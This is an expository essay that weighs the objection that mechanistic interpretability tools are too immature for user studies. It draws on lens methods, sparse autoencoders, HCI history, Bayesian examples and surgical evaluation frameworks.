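# Are interpretability tools too immature to be tested on users?

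## What does the objection say, and what do its terms mean?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because developers design only the training process. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training produces the mechanisms inside the model, and that in almost all cases developers do not understand them. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that explains a model's behaviour by its internal components and their causal roles. An interpretability tool is software or a method that shows a person something about a model's internal workings or lets the person change them.

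Researchers have built many interpretability tools, but it is less clear whether the tools help anyone besides their makers. The direct way to find out is to give a tool to other people and record what happens. One objection to doing this now is that the tools are too immature for the test to mean anything. The objection has no standard statement, but parts of it appear in work by several authors, most of whom were writing about something else.

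### A tool in use

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of processing stages called layers, each of which revises it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome".

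The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer. In simplified form, the model's output is softmax(*Wh*), where *h* is the last layer's activation, *W* is the matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens replaces *h* with an earlier layer's activation to show which word the model would produce if it had to stop there. The results are usually displayed as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Early layers often give superficial or unrelated words, while later layers converge on the final answer. The reading is only approximate. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear by layer 30, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

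The lens therefore shows what an activation contains, which is not the same as what the model uses. Activation patching tests the second of these by intervening. The worked example here comes from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for people without a research background, and it takes three runs of the model:

1. The user runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which gives "Paris", and keeps the activations.
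2. The user runs "The Colosseum is in the city of", which gives "Rome".
3. The user runs the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 replaces the activation for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the layer-20 activation for "Tower" from the Paris run.

The model now answers "Paris". The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the transplanted activation, so users can read an activation before moving it. The swap shows that this one activation was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts, but not that the model keeps the information only there or that the same spot matters for any other pair. For that reason, researchers run patching experiments across layers, positions and prompts.

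Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also come up often in the debate. Single units in a neural network tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an image model that has a clean car detector at one layer and spreads it across units that mostly detect dogs at the next. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature will match something a person can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

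### Studies, participants and baselines

In a user study, researchers record what happens when people other than the tool's authors use the tool or read its output. An author's demonstration of the Colosseum example on stage does not count as a user study.

A formative study is a small, early user study meant to improve a design. A controlled study evaluates a tool by comparing people who have it with people who have something else, ideally after assigning them at random. One project can include both. Lincroft's team held a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students before designing PatchLens. The team later randomly assigned 61 people to either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an existing teaching tool, and compared the two groups.

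That "something else" is the baseline, the simpler method or existing tool that the new one has to outperform. For a tool that helps people find faults in a model, a fair baseline might be to question the model and read its answers, without looking at its internals. If seven in ten investigators find the fault with the tool, that figure means little until we know how many find it without the tool. Sharkey and colleagues report several critics' complaint that interpretability research has left out such baselines and judged its tools by its own standards.

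Usability, which is how easy a tool is to operate, also differs from usefulness, which is whether the tool helps with a task that matters. Researchers often measure usability with the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that yields a score from 0 to 100, with 68 as the common benchmark for acceptable. People might find it very easy to drag an activation from one grid to another and still learn nothing that helps them catch a faulty model. Conversely, an awkward script could in principle be the only tool that finds the fault.

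Participants fall roughly into two groups. Lay participants have no background in AI research. Expert participants are people whose work could involve the tool, such as model developers, auditors and interpretability researchers. The groups can overlap, since an auditor with legal training may never have done AI research. She still counts as an expert participant because the study's task is part of her work.

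Researchers often can't measure progress toward their real goal directly, so they test a method on a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the goal. For example, an auditing game is a proxy for finding dangerous behaviours in a commercial model, where nobody can count the ones an investigator missed. In the game, one team deliberately trains a behaviour into a model and other people search for it, so success is easy to score.

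In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out a scheme that is still useful for classifying such studies. The most direct evaluation has real users do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of a system. A less demanding evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input, and can often use lay participants. The least demanding uses no people and relies on a formal measure, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy tasks" only for this last kind, whereas the wider sense above includes tasks that people perform.

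### Who the tools are for

Whether a lay participant is the wrong person to ask depends on who the tool is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, ends with a list of unsolved questions. The list's section on human interaction with model internals begins with the engineers who build and test AI systems, then says that interactive tools have "a much broader constituency".

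The review also describes an auditor who looks for bias or safety problems. The auditor could probe a network directly instead of relying on its behaviour in tests, and this probing might reveal rare but serious errors. The open questions include how to help auditors find possible failures, how to detect bias in a network's mechanisms, which interfaces would make an audit faster and more thorough, and how to present technical findings to policy makers.

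The list includes questions about how transparency can help end users trust a system to the right degree and whether they could have intuitive controls based on its mechanisms. The review cites a proposal for a dashboard beside a chatbot that would display, in real time, the internal features that influence its answers, with a warning when a safety-relevant feature becomes active. The list also includes more general questions about how to make complex mechanisms understandable to non-experts and how to balance simplicity against depth. Elsewhere it covers scientists in other fields, who might learn about proteins or disease from a model's internals if the methods did not require deep knowledge of machine learning.

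These are aspirations, and the same review says that interpretability research has so far produced few tools that people use to make the most advanced systems safer. But the list matters for the objection because many of its questions are about people. Measurements of a network alone cannot settle whether a dashboard leads its users to trust a chatbot appropriately. Tools of that sort are meant for lay people, so a study should also measure how hard they are to start using. That difficulty is nearly irrelevant for an SAE browser that only interpretability researchers will use.

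### The objection and its three strengths

Put as strongly as its parts allow, the objection runs:

1. Interpretability tools change so fast that the results of a user study expire before anyone can act on them.
2. Only experts can use the tools, so results from lay participants measure the barrier to entry and not the worth of the tool.
3. Readers would take a poor early result as a verdict on the whole idea, when it concerns one unfinished version.

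Therefore, testing on users should wait.

Each premise has some support in print. On the pace of change, Barez and colleagues write that the field's scope and standards are still evolving, and their survey covers the logit lens and two later relatives, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. On expertise, Lincroft and colleagues write that existing research tools require familiarity with a model's machinery, and that two widely used software libraries also require knowing how programmers implement language models in code. The premise about verdicts is a prediction about readers, and its support is less direct. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that interpretability researchers had no shared sense of how to evaluate their work, and a 2024 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research, warns that numbers in young fields can easily mislead. Neither passage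 is about failed user studies, so together they make it only plausible that readers would misjudge one.

The objection's conclusion has one near-precedent. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow that evaluation without people may be appropriate "when a method is not yet mature". They do not require it, and they also think such evaluation works best after human experiments have validated the kind of model in question.

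"Testing should wait" can mean at least three things: postponing all user studies, only controlled ones, or only those with lay participants.

| | Lay participants | Expert participants |
|---|---|---|
| Formative study | Forbidden under "no user studies" and "no lay studies" | Forbidden only under "no user studies" |
| Controlled study | Forbidden under all three | Forbidden under "no user studies" and "no controlled studies" |

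A researcher can consistently accept the ban on lay studies and reject the ban on user studies. A team that has built an SAE tool for auditors might recruit fifty people online, ask them to find a hidden behaviour in a model, and see almost all of them fail because they do not know what a feature is. A sensible researcher could call this result worthless and advise against repeating the study. The same researcher would still be right to run a user study with five working auditors, because a single afternoon could show that all five misread the feature labels in the same way, and the team could rewrite the labels the next day.

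The example also shows how far each premise supports the ban. The point about expertise rules out only lay studies. Rapid change counts most heavily against slow, expensive studies, which are usually controlled ones. The fear of a hasty verdict applies to results that circulate as judgements, not to notes that a team keeps for its next redesign. Anyone who defends the full ban has to hold that even a cheap, private session with experts would be wasteful or harmful.

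There are three replies to the objection. Early studies can identify dead ends before researchers spend more years on them. They can also expose overclaiming, which means saying more about what a tool shows, or whom it helps, than the evidence supports. And they can recruit experts instead of lay people. A newer proposal is to test the tools on AI agents for now instead of on people.

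## Why might testing an unfinished tool on users mislead?

The fullest case for waiting comes from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and that made user testing routine. Greenberg and Buxton had promoted usability testing for decades when they wrote *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* (2008). By then, almost every paper accepted at CHI, the field's main conference, included some evaluation, and about 70% of the evaluations were quantitative usability tests. Greenberg and Buxton thought that authors and reviewers had stopped asking whether a design was ready for such a test, and they argued that testing some designs this way could do harm.

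### Sketches and prototypes

A sketch, in their vocabulary, conveys the idea behind a design and leaves much of it rough or missing. A prototype is close enough to the finished product for clients or test participants to judge it. When a sketch is running software, people easily mistake it for a prototype, especially if it looks more polished than it is. Participants who test a sketch as if it were a prototype will run into serious faults because parts of it are not built yet. The sketch will look even worse if the study compares it with a conventional design that others have refined for years.

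It is easy to make the same mistake with interpretability tools. Suppose a researcher spends a week building a web page that lists the SAE features active on each token of a text. The page looks like a finished product, but a language model wrote the feature labels, nobody has checked them, and the search box finds only exact matches. Auditors who use the page then find no more faults in a model than auditors who only question the model. The features might be useless, the labels might be wrong, or the search box might be too crude, and the researcher cannot tell which from the score alone.

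Early testing can also set a team to work on the wrong problem. The usual cycle of building, testing and fixing improves a single design, which Greenberg and Buxton compare to climbing the nearest hill when there may be a higher one elsewhere. They want designers to sketch many ideas and choose among them before using tests to refine one. In the example, auditors would complain about the labels and the search box, and the team could spend a year improving both. A single warning when the model's internal state contradicts its answer might have served the auditors better than a list of features, but complaints about the list would not have led the team to that idea.

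Common test methods also reveal problems more easily than benefits. In a think-aloud session, for instance, participants say what they are thinking while they work, and the researcher notes where they get stuck. An hour of this produces a list of problems, but it will rarely show the benefit of an auditing tool that might catch one dangerous behaviour in a hundred audits. A decision to continue or stop should weigh problems against benefits, so a method that records mainly problems will bias it towards stopping. Greenberg and Buxton add that some early, faulty designs may have the most long-term potential, and that designers have no way of knowing which.

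### Inventions that would have tested badly

One of Greenberg and Buxton's historical examples is Sketchpad, a graphics editor that Ivan Sutherland produced in 1963. People operated it with a light pen and an array of buttons, switches and knobs. It became perhaps the most influential system in computer graphics. Sutherland did not test it on users, and Greenberg and Buxton think it would probably have done poorly if he had, because the controls were complicated and the display was bad.

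Douglas Engelbart demonstrated his NLS system in 1968 and influenced graphical interfaces, software for group work and linked text. He cared about extending what people could do with their minds, not about ease of use, and he expected highly trained office workers to operate the system. A study with untrained participants would therefore have tested people he never meant to serve, while one with trained office workers would have missed the ordinary people who later used his ideas for everyday tasks he had not foreseen. Researchers would have had to guess who would eventually use these ideas and for what, and they would probably have guessed wrong.

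Greenberg and Buxton conclude from such cases that usability tests would likely have been meaningless, because testing an immature technology would bring out "its limitations rather than its promise". But nobody ran the imagined tests, and the examples are selected. Sutherland and Engelbart are famous because their ideas succeeded, and a list of famous successes leaves out the clumsy systems that would have rightly failed such tests. The cases only make it plausible that a valuable idea can fail an early test. They don't show how often an idea that fails is valuable, which a team needs to know when deciding whether to abandon a tool.

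Greenberg and Buxton also limit their own claim, writing that dropping usability testing altogether would be just as inappropriate as demanding it everywhere. In a footnote, they say researchers can learn much of interest from usability tests of small trial deployments, as a way to inform critique of the design. They also say that rejecting compulsory usability tests does not mean accepting "hand-waving and slick demos" in their place. Designers should at least explain why they made their choices, what alternatives they considered and what problems they expect. The model is the design studio, where colleagues question a designer about unfinished work and suggest changes.

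However, critique works only if the critics are competent. In *CHI 2008 Conf* (2008), a report on the conference session, an attendee doubts that the conference's mostly academic reviewers had enough practical experience to recognise good design without a user study. The same doubt applies to interpretability. If nobody outside the project tries a tool, only its makers and their colleagues can judge it, and they already know what a feature is and may not notice that the labels confuse an auditor.

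### Early contact, later numbers

In *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023) warn that quantifying too early discourages innovation, because a radically new interface will score worse than a polished one on many measures. They suggest that when no meaningful baseline exists, researchers ask whether an early experimental design merits evaluation. They also think that running no study is better than running a perfunctory one.

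One of their cases concerns a paper on a software library, submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. Two reviewers scored it very low, partly because it contained no user studies. The conference accepted it anyway, noting in its final decision that the library had been in use for years and had thousands of users, which anonymous review had hidden from the reviewers. The case shows that a demand for a user study can be pointless, but we can learn little from it about unfinished tools, because this library was finished and widely used.

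For early work, Bylinskii and colleagues recommend interviewing prospective users and watching them work before building anything, then walking them through a rough version in what they call a concept test. Playful Palette, a colour-mixing tool for digital painting, was designed around observations of how artists used paint palettes and later evaluated with a different group of artists. Iconate, a program that suggests icons, also began with a study of professional designers. Later evaluations showed that professionals wanted the program only for trying out ideas, while novices were happy to use it for the final icon, a difference that a satisfaction score averaged over both groups would have hidden.

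This advice counts against the full ban on user studies. Bylinskii and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort scoring tools early on and more time with users, and they complain that researchers who consult users only at the end have no time to act on what they learn. Before writing any code, an interpretability team could watch three auditors examine a model with their current methods. The notes from those sessions couldn't be mistaken for an evaluation of the tool, because it wouldn't exist yet.

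### How interpretability researchers treat immaturity

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), who had built tools for handling ethical problems in AI development, also accept that a narrow focus on evaluation may suppress innovation, but they still call for more evaluation. Their paper, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 such tools, including checklists and fairness-testing software. Most of the evaluations were small qualitative laboratory studies of usability. They did not show whether the tools changed how anyone developed AI, and this would remain unknown if tests were postponed.

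Two position papers from 2026 start from the premise that interpretability is immature, and both call for more evaluation. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) grant that a new field benefits from a flexible start. But they believe researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards for experiments, provided the standards are minimal and open to revision. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. The paper is about checking experiments rather than testing tools on users, so it bears on the objection only by analogy.

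Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field has not fully matured because it lacks agreed standards. They say mainstream machine learning matured as researchers had to show gains on shared benchmarks and moved from toy problems to real tasks. They do not require every exploratory project to have practical results at once, but they hold that the field mainly lacks evaluation criteria, not new methods. If they are right, evaluating tools helps the field mature, so waiting for maturity before evaluating them would delay it.

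Barez and colleagues recommend including human studies in evaluations today. In one task, people read an explanation of a model component and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. In another, they look for the cause of an error in the model's output. Both tasks have a baseline in which participants get no explanation. Barez and colleagues also caution that such studies are expensive and that participants' expertise can distort the results, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a specialist in another field, and vice versa. They present these as difficulties in designing the studies, not as reasons to postpone them.

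### The exception for methods that are "not yet mature"

Doshi-Velez and Kim come closer than any of these to letting researchers wait before testing on users. They describe three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation, with real users and real tasks, gives the strongest evidence, and an important baseline for it is how much an explanation written by another person would help. Human-grounded evaluation, with people and simplified tasks, suits general questions, such as which explanations people follow best under time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure and no people, which spares researchers the expense of human experiments and the need for ethical approval.

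They write only that evaluation without people "may also be appropriate" when a method is immature or when human experiments would be unethical. They don't define maturity or explain the exception for immature methods.

The exception is also hard to reconcile with Doshi-Velez and Kim's preference for using formal measures after human experiments. A formal measure can safely replace people when earlier studies have shown that it tracks what people understand. Researchers are least likely to have such studies for a new method, so a team that relies on the exception is guessing that its measure tracks human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim also hold that a claim should match the type of evaluation behind it, so the team could report that few of its features are active at once, but not that auditors understand them.

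### Numbers in a young field

An episode at Anthropic shows how badly such a guess can go wrong. Olah and Jermyn (2024) use it in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* to support a general warning. They write that interpretability has no established paradigm and that even its basic concepts, such as features, are open to dispute. Researchers in mature fields know what their standard measures mean, whereas some interpretability papers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to a property of interest and then measure the metric with great care. But careful measurement doesn't show that the claimed correspondence holds.

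The episode concerned the training of SAEs, which have to reconstruct a model's activations while keeping few features active. Their training therefore includes a penalty on activity. The usual L1 penalty grows in proportion to a feature's activation. It pushes weak activations to zero, as intended, but it also makes strong ones smaller than they should be, which is called shrinkage. The team tried replacing it with (*A*/*B*) tanh(*Bx*), where *x* is the activation and *A* and *B* are constants. This penalty rises at the same rate as an L1 penalty when *x* is small, so it still pushes weak activations towards zero, but it flattens out when *x* is large, and the push almost disappears.

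Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the new SAEs did better on summary measures. They offered a better trade-off between how few features were active and how well the model performed when it ran on the reconstructed activations, often by a wide margin. But when researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many more features were active very often, some over 10% of the time. The team varied both constants and made small changes to the architecture, but could not correct the problem and set the approach aside as no longer promising.

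Olah and Jermyn do not discuss user studies, so extending their warning to them is an inference, though a reasonable one. The share of auditors who find a planted fault is also a single number used to measure something vaguer, in this case whether a tool helps people oversee AI models. In a young field, nobody can yet be sure that the number tracks that property. But the inference does not support replacing people with automatic measures, because in the tanh case the automatic measures misled the team, and human inspection, by the researchers themselves rather than outside users, corrected the mistake. Olah and Jermyn also warn that researchers fool themselves very easily with qualitative work, which is a reason to have someone other than the researchers look.

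Eleven months after the first report, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described a training recipe that again used a tanh penalty. This time the team combined it with a different activation function, in which a feature stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, and with a small extra penalty on features that fail to activate. Anthropic did not comment on the reversal, so the reason for it is uncertain. Still, the reversal shows that a negative result can be due to one configuration rather than the idea behind it, and that publishing such a result need not end work on the idea. In both updates, Anthropic asks readers to treat the contents like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, and a team could release an early user study with the same request.

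### How much an early null result should count

An example with invented numbers illustrates how early user studies might mislead. Of 1,000 interpretability methods, 300 are valuable, meaning that a finished tool based on any of them would help its users, and the other 700 are worthless. Each method goes into an early user study that either favours the tool over the baseline or gives a null result. Because the tools are rough, the studies favour only 30% of the valuable methods. They also favour 5% of the worthless ones by chance.

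The study then gives positive results for 90 valuable methods and 35 worthless ones, so a positive result raises the probability that a method is valuable from 30% to 72%. The remaining 875 methods get a null result, and 210 of them are valuable, so a null result lowers the probability from 30% to 24%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figures. The odds that a method is valuable start at 3 to 7. A positive result multiplies them by 0.30/0.05, which is 6, and a null result multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

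If the tools mature so that a study favours 80% of the valuable methods and still 5% of the worthless ones, only 60 valuable methods get a null result, alongside the same 665 worthless ones. The probability that a method with a null result is valuable then falls to about 8%.

| Study | Valuable methods it favours | Worthless methods it favours | Probability of value after a null | Probability of value after a positive |
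|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tool | 30% | 5% | 24% | 72% |
| Mature tool | 80% | 5% | 8% | 87% |
| Early tool, favourable tasks | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Reading an early null result as if it came from a mature tool is a serious mistake. If funders dropped every method with an early null, they would lose 210 of the 300 valuable ones. On this point, the concern about hasty verdicts is sound. Repeating the study doesn't help much. After two independent early nulls, there is still about a 19% chance that the method is valuable, and it takes about five to match a single null from a mature tool. Repeated studies of the same rough tool also aren't independent, because the same broken search box hampers participants each time. The team would learn more from watching participants struggle with it once and then repairing it than from four more scores.

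The last row of the table shows a different problem, which is that the tasks can favour the tool. Greenberg and Buxton observe that researchers often create a situation favourable to their new technique without being aware of it, and that it would be surprising if they could not find at least one. Suppose researchers choose tasks on which worthless methods succeed as often as valuable ones, 30% of the time. The probability that the method is valuable then stays at 30% whatever the result, so the study provides no evidence either way. Waiting for the tool to mature does not solve this problem. If a mature tool succeeds on 80% of hand-picked tasks and a worthless one would too, the result is still no evidence that the tool is valuable. Sharkey and colleagues' highest standard for interpretability tools is fair comparison with relevant baselines on real-world tasks, and they report that attempts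 to meet it with current techniques have not shown consistent usefulness.

With the first set of numbers, an early null from an immature tool should be given little weight. A ban on testing would also discard the positive results, which come from one early study in eight and more than double the probability that a method is valuable. To justify a ban, a defender has to assume much rougher tools. If a study favoured only 6% of valuable methods and 5% of worthless ones, a positive result would raise the probability that a method is valuable from 30% to just 34%, and a null would barely change it. Such a controlled study would waste the participants' time. Even then, a formative study could be worth running, because participants would find many problems for the team to fix.

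## If the tools keep changing, can a study's result last?

Even a good study of a finished tool is of little use if everyone has switched to a different tool before the results come out. This is the objection's first premise, and we can check it against the history of the tools. The logit lens dates from 2020. If later tools had displaced it within a year or two, a user study of it would now be only of historical interest.

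### Six years of tools

The logit lens first worked on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, where its readings from successive layers moved fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction. By 2021 its inventor had found that it extracted little of use from the openly available GPT-Neo models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, reported similar trouble with two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of those models' layers, the lens's top word was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next word. On one GPT-Neo model, the lens was also systematically biased towards some words. Its average word probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small model differed from a much larger one of the same family by only 0.0068 bits.

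This episode is good evidence for the objection. Suppose a user study in 2020 had found that people could use the lens to follow GPT-2's predictions from layer to layer. Within a year, that result would have failed to hold for the same lens on a different model, GPT-Neo.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer. In simplified form, it replaces softmax(*Wh*) with softmax(*W*(*Ah* + *b*)). Researchers train the matrix *A* and the constants *b* so that the reading at that layer matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The corrected readings predicted the output better and had much less bias. A correction trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA. On one set of test texts it did as well as a correction trained on Vicuna itself, and on another it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse.

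SAEs for language models followed in 2023, and researchers applied them to much larger models in 2024. Circuit tracing came in 2025. Researchers who use it build a more readable stand-in for the model, then trace how the stand-in's features affect one another to produce an answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change to an activation would alter the model's last layer, both at that token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix *J* per layer, and the lens computes softmax(*WJh*), again in simplified form. It lists words that the activation disposes the model to say at some point, not necessarily next.

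Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward and never ranked "Mars" first. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens did best on every set and the tuned lens did worst. They call the logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice, and say that in their experience the tuned lens adds no useful signal to the other two.

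In this team's work, the 2020 logit lens has outlasted the tuned lens, which was designed to correct it. The 2023 comparison was still sound, because the tuned lens remains the best of the three at predicting the model's output, which its makers trained it to do. Gurnee's team wanted to see intermediate steps and judged its own method on tests it had designed for that purpose. In a 2023 user study, people would probably have guessed the model's answer better with the tuned lens, but they might have found a hidden step more easily with the logit lens. Either result could still be informative in 2026 if the researchers had said which task they used.

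| Tool | Published | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 2020 | In use at Anthropic and the basis of PatchLens |
| Tuned lens | 2023 | Best predictor of a model's output, but of no added use to Gurnee and colleagues |
| SAEs | 2023, larger models in 2024 | Used in several of the Jacobian lens experiments, despite disappointing results elsewhere |
| Circuit tracing | 2025 | Barez and colleagues survey it among current methods |
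| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | New, with public code and an online demonstration |

At most one of these five tools has fallen out of favor, and only one team reports that it has. The list is biased, because tools that vanished quickly never became famous enough to appear on it. It also doesn't show how much each tool has changed. Researchers keep changing how they train SAEs, for example, as Anthropic's reversal over the tanh penalty shows. The premise that tools keep changing is therefore right about versions but mostly wrong about families of methods, at least for the best-known tools.

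### What expires and what lasts

How long a finding lasts depends on what it is about, and the findings from the workshop that preceded PatchLens lasted for very different lengths of time. The thirteen philosophy students ran the logit lens from a programming notebook, and they had to read function signatures and chain Python calls to answer even a simple question. That finding was about one interface. It stopped applying when the team replaced the notebook with a page where users drag activations from cell to cell, but it had served its purpose by then.

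A finding about a family of methods lasts longer than one about a single method. All three lenses read out single tokens, so they show only a piece of a longer word. The Jacobian lens, for example, shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". If a study in 2021 had found that people misread such fragments, the warning would also have applied to the tuned lens in 2023 and the Jacobian lens in 2026. It would only now be starting to become outdated, because Gurnee and colleagues also describe an experimental variant that covers about 12,700 whole words.

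The display has lasted just as long. The logit lens's coloured grid, or heatmap, dates from 2020, Belrose's team used the same grid in 2023, and the viewer for the Jacobian lens still has one. Ten of the thirteen workshop participants said they were "not at all" or only "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, and several asked for a more direct view of what happened to each token. They would have the same difficulty with any of the three lenses.

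Other findings are about the reader. The students were confused to learn that the model predicts a next token at every position in the text, not just at the end. A different lens won't remove that confusion, because it comes from what people assume about language models. Lincroft and colleagues also cite research on older tools that score how much each part of an input mattered to a prediction. In that research, machine-learning practitioners trusted the tools too much and used them for purposes the tools did not support. End users thought highlighted regions had caused a decision when the model did not rely on them.

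People may misread an SAE or a Jacobian lens in the same way, but the older studies can't establish that, and Lincroft's team points out that studies in this literature have not examined whether non-experts can make productive use of mechanistic explanations. A single study rarely shows how general its findings are. Researchers learn that a mistake comes from readers rather than from one tool when they see it again with a different tool. Waiting for the tools to settle before running the first study would also delay that comparison.

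### A nine-month study of a three-month interface

Suppose a team releases a new interface for its SAE browser every three months, and a controlled study of the browser with auditors takes nine months from recruitment to write-up. If the auditors use version 1, the team will be on version 4 by the time the results appear.

The study finds three problems. The search box misses features because it accepts only exact matches. Auditors treat a feature's label as a complete account of what the feature does. They also stop looking for other interpretations once they find one that fits their suspicion. If each new version of the tool had a 50% chance of removing the first problem, 10% for the second and 2% for the third, each finding would survive three new versions with probability (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the chance that one new version removes the problem. These percentages are invented, but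 their order is plausible.

| Finding | Still true when the study appears | Still true a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Search box accepts only exact matches | 13% | 1% |
| Auditors take labels as complete accounts | 73% | 48% |
| Auditors stop at the first reading that fits | 94% | 87% |

The study will also have an overall score. For example, auditors might find the planted fault in 60% of cases with the browser and 50% without it. That score combines the effects of all three problems and describes version 1, which nobody uses any more. The main score of a controlled study may therefore be the first of its results to go out of date. If the researchers also record what the auditors misread and why, most of that record will still be useful when version 4 comes out.

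The fate of the search-box finding has more to do with the delay than with the testing. The first auditor to use the browser would have hit the problem within an hour, and the team could have fixed the box in version 2. A study should take less time than the thing it studies will last. An afternoon's session suits a search box, while nine months is reasonable for studying how auditors weigh evidence, since the answer is likely to outlast several interfaces.

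### How medicine tests things that change

Medicine faced this problem before interpretability did, because surgeons alter operations as they learn them and manufacturers revise devices between trials. The health economist Martin Buxton (not the Bill Buxton who wrote with Greenberg) observed in *Problems in the Economic Appraisal of New Health Technology* (1987) that it is always too early for a rigorous evaluation until suddenly it is too late, a remark that became known as Buxton's law. While a technique is changing, its developers can argue that a trial would be unfair. By the time it has settled, hospitals have bought the equipment, surgeons have trained on it, and many of them think it wrong to deny the technique to half the patients in a trial.

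Surgical researchers responded with a framework called IDEAL, which McCulloch and colleagues set out in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (2009). The name stands for five stages:

1. Idea: a surgeon tries a new procedure on one patient or a few and reports what happened.
2. Development: a small group keeps changing the procedure, reports every case in order and records when and why it made each change.
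3. Exploration: more surgeons adopt the procedure, agree on what it consists of and measure how long it takes to learn.
4. Assessment: researchers compare it with the existing treatment, normally in a randomised trial.
5. Long-term study: registries follow patients to pick up rare or late harms.

A surgeon whose procedure is still in the development stage can fairly say that it is too early for a randomised trial, but she still has to publish the record required at that stage. Under the same rule, an interpretability team could postpone a controlled study while its tool changes every month, but it would be expected to run formative studies in the meantime and report each change with its reason.

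Some trial designs let the treatment change during the trial. In *Trials and Fast Changing Technologies* (2000), Lilford and colleagues proposed "tracker" studies, which would assign patients at random from early on and let treatments develop, and new ones join, as results accumulate. American rules for medical device trials also let a sponsor make developmental changes in response to what the trial reveals, without prior approval, if the changes do not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. The sponsor must still notify the regulator. A similar rule for interpretability might count a tool with a repaired search box as the same tool, but one switched from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens as a different tool.

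A tracker study needs many participants, though, and these are harder to find for interpretability tools than for surgery. Suppose each version of the SAE browser is studied with twenty auditors, each examining one model. Ten use the browser and ten only question the model. If the true success rates are 50% with the browser and 40% without it, the standard error of the measured difference (the typical size of its random error) is about 22 percentage points, more than twice the real gain of ten. Pooling three versions reduces it to about 13 points, and reducing it to 5 would take 200 auditors in each group. Several hospitals together can find 400 patients for a common operation, but a team would struggle to find 400 auditors every three months, unless AI agents can stand in for most of them.

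Surgeons also broadly agree on what to count, such as deaths, complications and repeat operations, while interpretability researchers have no agreed list. They can count the planted faults found in an auditing game, but this is a much more disputable proxy for safer AI systems than survival is for a successful operation. So a tracker study could carefully follow every version of a tool and still measure the wrong thing.

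Testing an early interpretability tool is less dangerous than testing an early version of an operation, which can kill someone. A crude feature browser used in a practice audit wastes a few hours of an auditor's time. The early IDEAL stages are therefore easier to copy than the randomised trial, and they are better suited to a tool that is still changing.

### When is a tool mature enough?

Doshi-Velez and Kim made an exception for immature methods but didn't define maturity, so people can keep postponing user studies without saying when they should begin. The history of the lenses shows how long this can continue. In 2021, a sceptic could have pointed out that the logit lens failed on GPT-Neo. In 2023, the tuned lens had only just appeared. In 2026, the newest lens still reads mostly single tokens and shows little of use in the first third of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that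 some of its readings make no sense to them. A rule that postpones user studies for as long as a tool has a real defect would have postponed them for six years and would still be postponing them.

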